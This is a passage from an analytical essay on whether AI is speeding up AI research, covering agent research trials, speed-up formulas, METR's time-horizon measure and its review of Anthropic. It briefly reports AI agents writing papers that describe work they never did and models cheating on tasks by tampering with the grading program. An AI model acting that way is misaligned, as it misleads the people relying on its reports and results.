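Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclosed that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The marks were so low that bias probably did not decide the outcome, but it could have affected which questions the team chose and how it explained the failures. The original researchers had also worked for months rather than six days, but the agents stopped with time and money left, so the shorter time limit does little to explain their results. Kirgis and colleagues raise a better objection themselves, which is that nobody knows how much progress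 at AI companies depends on open-ended research of this kind and how much comes from improving measurable scores.

A larger test in October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), included newer models. It used 15 unsolved problems from ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and machine learning. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good one must meet. Nine agents, which could read those conditions, each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check on honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on four, and the others on none.

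Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade its own work, so its score of 11 may be too high. But the standard was strict, since a single unmet condition failed a whole paper. No human team attempted the same problems for comparison. Even so, the result makes it hard to blame the August failures entirely on old models.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that such failures are evidence only about a particular model on a particular date. They cite Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, on which Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. The software around a model matters too. ScientistTwo, a system that also uses Opus 4.8, has written papers that human reviewers judged comparable to accepted conference papers.

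But a program can score ScientistTwo's tasks, which was not true of the questions that Opus 4.8 failed in August. A computer can also check a mathematical proof. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took only 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, a far harder problem than those in a typical conference paper. AI agents' main weakness therefore seems to be judging their own progress when nothing else does it for them. Scores on measurable tasks have risen fast, but this is only indirect evidence that the weakness is disappearing.

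### From a faster task to faster research

A large speed-up on some tasks can produce a much smaller one for a whole project. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 6 days for the first part and 40 for the second. The total is 46 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still need 40 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times.

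This assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Researchers may be able to use more of the cheap kind to save on the expensive kind, for instance by programming and running ten experiments when they would once have thought hard about which one to run. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), allowed for this with the formula

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the speed-up in all the researcher's work, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is the speed-up in coding. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between code and other work, and it is zero when the two are used in fixed proportions. The table assumes β is 60%.

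| σ | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 60.4 |

Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research. Kwa used the formula to argue that when Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as before, their research isn't necessarily going eight times as fast. The eightfold rise also suggests that either σ is above zero, meaning extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the extra code adds little. If half the work was coding and the proportions were fixed, even staff who could code instantly would finish only twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code.

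Evidence from companies suggests that the slower steps matter a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. In a survey of 637 scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who save time with AI reported spending more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

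In the 100-day project, making the first part a hundred times as fast instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5. Keeping that part at ten times and making the other 40% four times as fast would raise it to 6.25. If the proportions stay roughly fixed, an explosion therefore depends much less on further gains in coding than on whether agents learn to choose experiments, recognise dead ends and judge results, which they did badly in the August and October tests.

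Researchers who work six times as fast may not make AI improve six times as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments. A controlled trial of the whole process would require randomly chosen AI companies to stop using AI, and none would agree. Evidence about the overall pace has to come from observing companies at work, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but observers can't hold the other causes of progress constant.

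## Observation: measured AI progress and AI companies' own research

Researchers track the overall pace of AI progress by testing each new model and studying the records of the companies that build them. In November 2026, METR did both and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress.

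### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

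odds of success = (h/t)^k

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 67 minutes or less.

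A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with this horizon can't necessarily replace 12 hours of an employee's work, because the people METR timed were new to the material, and an employee who knew the project would have been quicker. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work.

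METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that models at the time succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Since 2024 they have doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months on average.

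By May 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. For one model that year, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model cheats if it gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its answer.

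One decision about scoring can matter so much because the curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a third. A model that succeeds on 45% of the 16-hour tasks has a horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 11 hours. If counting its cheating as success raises that 45% to 84%, the horizon becomes about 270 hours, far longer than any task in the set. Checking the higher figure would require tasks that take a professional nearly seven working weeks, and METR would have to pay several people to complete each one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

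### Steady growth and acceleration

A horizon that doubles every four months is growing very fast but at a constant rate, because each doubling takes as long as the last. In the table, three imaginary models start with a horizon of one hour. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time passed | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
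|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| Two years | 11 hours | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| Three years | 35 hours | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

The last column reaches infinity after 40 months, but after the first year it is only two hours ahead of steady growth. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement, so a year of data can't show whether AI is on the second path or the third.

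The change from seven-month to four-month doublings was a real increase in the growth rate, but AI doing AI research can't explain much of it. The faster growth began in 2024, and until February 2025 AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted. A more likely cause is companies' heavy use of reinforcement learning, which began around then, to train models on problems with checkable answers. Progress can evidently speed up a lot without any feedback loop, so researchers would still need to find the cause of any new acceleration.

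Epoch AI's capabilities index avoids some of the trouble with long tasks. It combines scores from many tests by giving each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. The predicted score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model as capable as the test is difficult should score 50%. Because many models take several of the same tests, the index can put an old model and a new one on one scale even if they have no test in common. When models reach full marks on an old test, Epoch AI can add a harder one. The index also rose about twice as fast from early 2024 as it had before, which suggests that the faster time-horizon trend is not merely a product of METR's choice of tasks.

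However, neither measure has a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps the way a thermometer does. On Epoch AI's index, equal steps mean equal changes in the odds of a correct answer on a given test, which needn't mean equal gains in the ability to do research. Relabelling the vertical axis can straighten any rising curve, so a doubled rate on the index may reflect the index's scale. It is good evidence of faster progress only if other measures, built differently, speed up at the same time.

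### What Anthropic disclosed

Test scores also can't show what is happening inside AI companies. Anthropic published some of its own data in mid-2026 in *When AI builds itself*. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. Code merged per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024 but had since risen to eight times that level.

Anthropic warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Programmers and their AI tools saved about a billion sets of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025 and were saving them at a rate of 14 billion a year by mid-2026, but few people would say that the world's software was improving 14 times as fast. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half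 of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings. It describes so large a gain as very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at about 1.6 times. In the simple model where software progress rises with the square root of labour, a fourfold gain doubles the speed of progress, while a 1.6-fold gain raises it by only about a quarter.

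Anthropic accepted that the true figure was probably below four, partly because METR had found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. Other surveys give lower figures. In one by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's staff gave lower estimates than the other respondents. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic used to argue that its models posed little risk, saying that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

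Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative because they compare models on the same task. Each new model tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic trains its real models 52 times as fast. But the improvement within a year is large, and agents also did well at this kind of well-defined work in METR's and Prime Intellect's experiments.

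Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers was known to have chosen a poor next step. Models were given the work up to that point and proposed a step of their own. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's step to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. If three-quarters of a researcher's decisions are good, Mythos Preview would do better on about 31% of all decisions, and a company that always followed it would usually be worse off.

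In another project, Anthropic had a group of agents work on how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer well to the full-sized models that Anthropic sells.

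Anthropic chose which of these results to publish, and it published them days after filing to sell shares to the public, as Tom's Hardware noted. It therefore had good reason to show investors that its product is improving quickly. The same document also contains results that count against a large speed-up, mostly in footnotes. One of them is a new bottleneck, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

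### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind's disclosure in October 2026, by contrast, suggested that AI progress was not accelerating. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published that month, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

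On 29 November The News International published an interview, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October finding could both be true. If easy ideas are running out, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in each new gain even though progress stayed linear. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The October finding deserves more weight on pace because it rests on a measurement.

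A company can hand most of its coding to AI and see no large change in how fast its models improve, which is the important result for an intelligence explosion. This is consistent with how partial automation works, since the slowest steps limit the overall pace. Anthropic's 80% figure is therefore not enough on its own to determine how fast its models are improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

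METR had more evidence to work with. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR describes "unprecedented access to internal data", including test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in each kind of training, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

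METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, comparing how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier period came after the speed-up of 2024, so the baseline was already high. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The last column of the table applies that 80% to each estimate, treating the causes as factors that multiply, so a doubling becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure when they shortened their forecasts.

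| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4) |

The third row casts the most doubt on the headline figure. METR offered two explanations for why the estimate falls when other developers' models are included. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep and mean the real acceleration was much smaller. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors', in which case the higher figure is closer to the truth.

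More computing power was the obvious rival explanation. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might just be a larger model than usual, in which case later models would fall back towards the old pace. METR, which could see how much computing Anthropic used for training, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This is probably its most valuable finding, since outsiders could only guess at that figure. But more computing for experiments, better ideas or more staff could also have sped up progress, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up when it began in late 2025. The 80% is therefore an untested guess about how much of the current pace would disappear without AI.

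Chan and Huamani (2026) also report METR's warning, in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the gain may be limited to tasks a computer or a language model can grade. Scores on Anthropic's tests are also close to full marks, and an index has little information to draw on when most answers are right. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

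Most of the reasons for these conclusions are secret. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR wrote that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full data might not settle the matter even for readers who trust METR's honesty. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the team, who declined, and that midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

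METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, although commercial interest might have led the company to exaggerate it. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

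A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Shortly before METR's report came out, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded that it already had. A company can thus have reason to seem fast when it is selling shares and slow when a number would trigger its own safety rules. The figures it chooses to disclose can be biased in either direction, so readers can't correct them by always adjusting downwards.

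### Naam's missing acceleration

Naam argued in September 2026 that the data don't show the acceleration that an intelligence explosion should produce. This is a fair test, because if AI is already improving AI in a way that feeds on itself, growth rates should be rising. A steep curve with a constant growth rate is what we would expect if AI were simply a well-funded technology making fast progress, though many people treat steep curves as signs of an explosion.

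Mowshowitz replies that outsiders were judging progress by the wrong models. He concedes that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. But companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and he thinks the single-jump account no longer fits the evidence.

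The timing also makes Naam's test hard to pass. If the speed-up began in late 2025, there was less than a year of data by September 2026, and over so short a period, growth that is just starting to accelerate looks almost the same as steady growth. Finding no acceleration is therefore only weak evidence against it. METR's figure can't show whether the pace is still climbing either, because it compares the average pace in one year with the average in an earlier period, and a single lasting rise from one steady rate to another would give the same result. Its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to show whether Anthropic moved faster in the second half of the year than in the first.

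Naam's claim was reasonable in September but is weaker now. METR's report is good evidence that one leading company sped up and that AI was probably the main reason, but it isn't evidence that the speed-up is growing, which an explosion requires. If the speed-up is growing, the next such comparison should find well over two years of progress at the old rate in one year, and other companies' measurements should start to show acceleration too. If next year's figure is still about two, Naam will have been closer to the truth than his critics.

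### Mathematics and the world economy

Outside AI research, mathematics shows the sharpest change. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong forum user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That is at least 70 times the average pace for those 34 years, and the earlier record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to search for than proofs, made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

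The change is so large that it shows up under any reasonable baseline. But steady improvement in AI can produce a burst of results. A slightly stronger model may prove many famous conjectures of similar difficulty within weeks when its predecessor could prove none. The first transatlantic flight was also a sudden result of steady improvement. Companies also used enormous amounts of computing on these problems because they are famous. The pace can't last on a fixed list, since the remaining 68 problems would run out in about thirteen months.

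The count therefore measures what AI can do in a field where a computer can check the answer, and it is only weak evidence about whether AI research is accelerating. It is evidence against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read. It also fits Forethought's view that mathematics could be one of the fields that advance fastest.

World output shows no comparable acceleration. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 forecast growth of 3.3% for 2026, slightly below the 2000–2019 average of 3.7%. Even the mildest stage of Christiano's test requires growth of about 9%. In the United States, where companies adopted AI early, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour of work was 1.9% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, close to its long-run average growth of about 2%. That quarter came just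 before the acceleration METR measured, so the figure can't reflect the effects of the newest models.

Ordinary economic growth is strong evidence that no takeoff has happened in the economic sense used by Hanson and Christiano, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. Proving a conjecture adds almost nothing to output, and firms take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Anthropic expects that even if AI research becomes fully automatic, slow processes elsewhere will set the pace of change for most people. A feedback loop inside a few companies could run for some time before it showed up in statistics for a world economy of more than $100 trillion.

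### Better measures

Several proposals from 2026 would replace lines of code and staff impressions with more direct measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking the share of research spending that goes on computing instead of people, and how researchers divide their time. If AI is taking over the work, spending should shift towards the chips that run it, and people should spend less time carrying out experiments and more time choosing and checking them. Companies already have both figures in their accounts and calendars. However, these figures measure how much of the work is automated, and Google DeepMind's experience suggests that much of it can be automated without changing the pace of progress.

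METR has worked on measures of output. Its summary of *Metrics of Agent Ability*, by Tom Cunningham, describes ways to compare agents with people as spending on each rises, which is the idea behind the expenditure horizon in the speedrun experiment. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security. A company cannot easily pick out favorable results from such records, and many of them go back to well before language models. But discoveries differ in importance, so someone has to decide in advance which ones count.

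METR recommended that company surveys use larger samples, more finely graded answers and different framing. It also recommended other indicators that would give earlier warning. A company could also repeat METR's fixed research task with every new model and publish all the results, including the disappointing ones.

The measure most directly relevant to an explosion is r, the return to research effort. If companies published how fast their software and their research effort are growing, economists could check whether r falls as AI takes over more of the work. During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other evidence.
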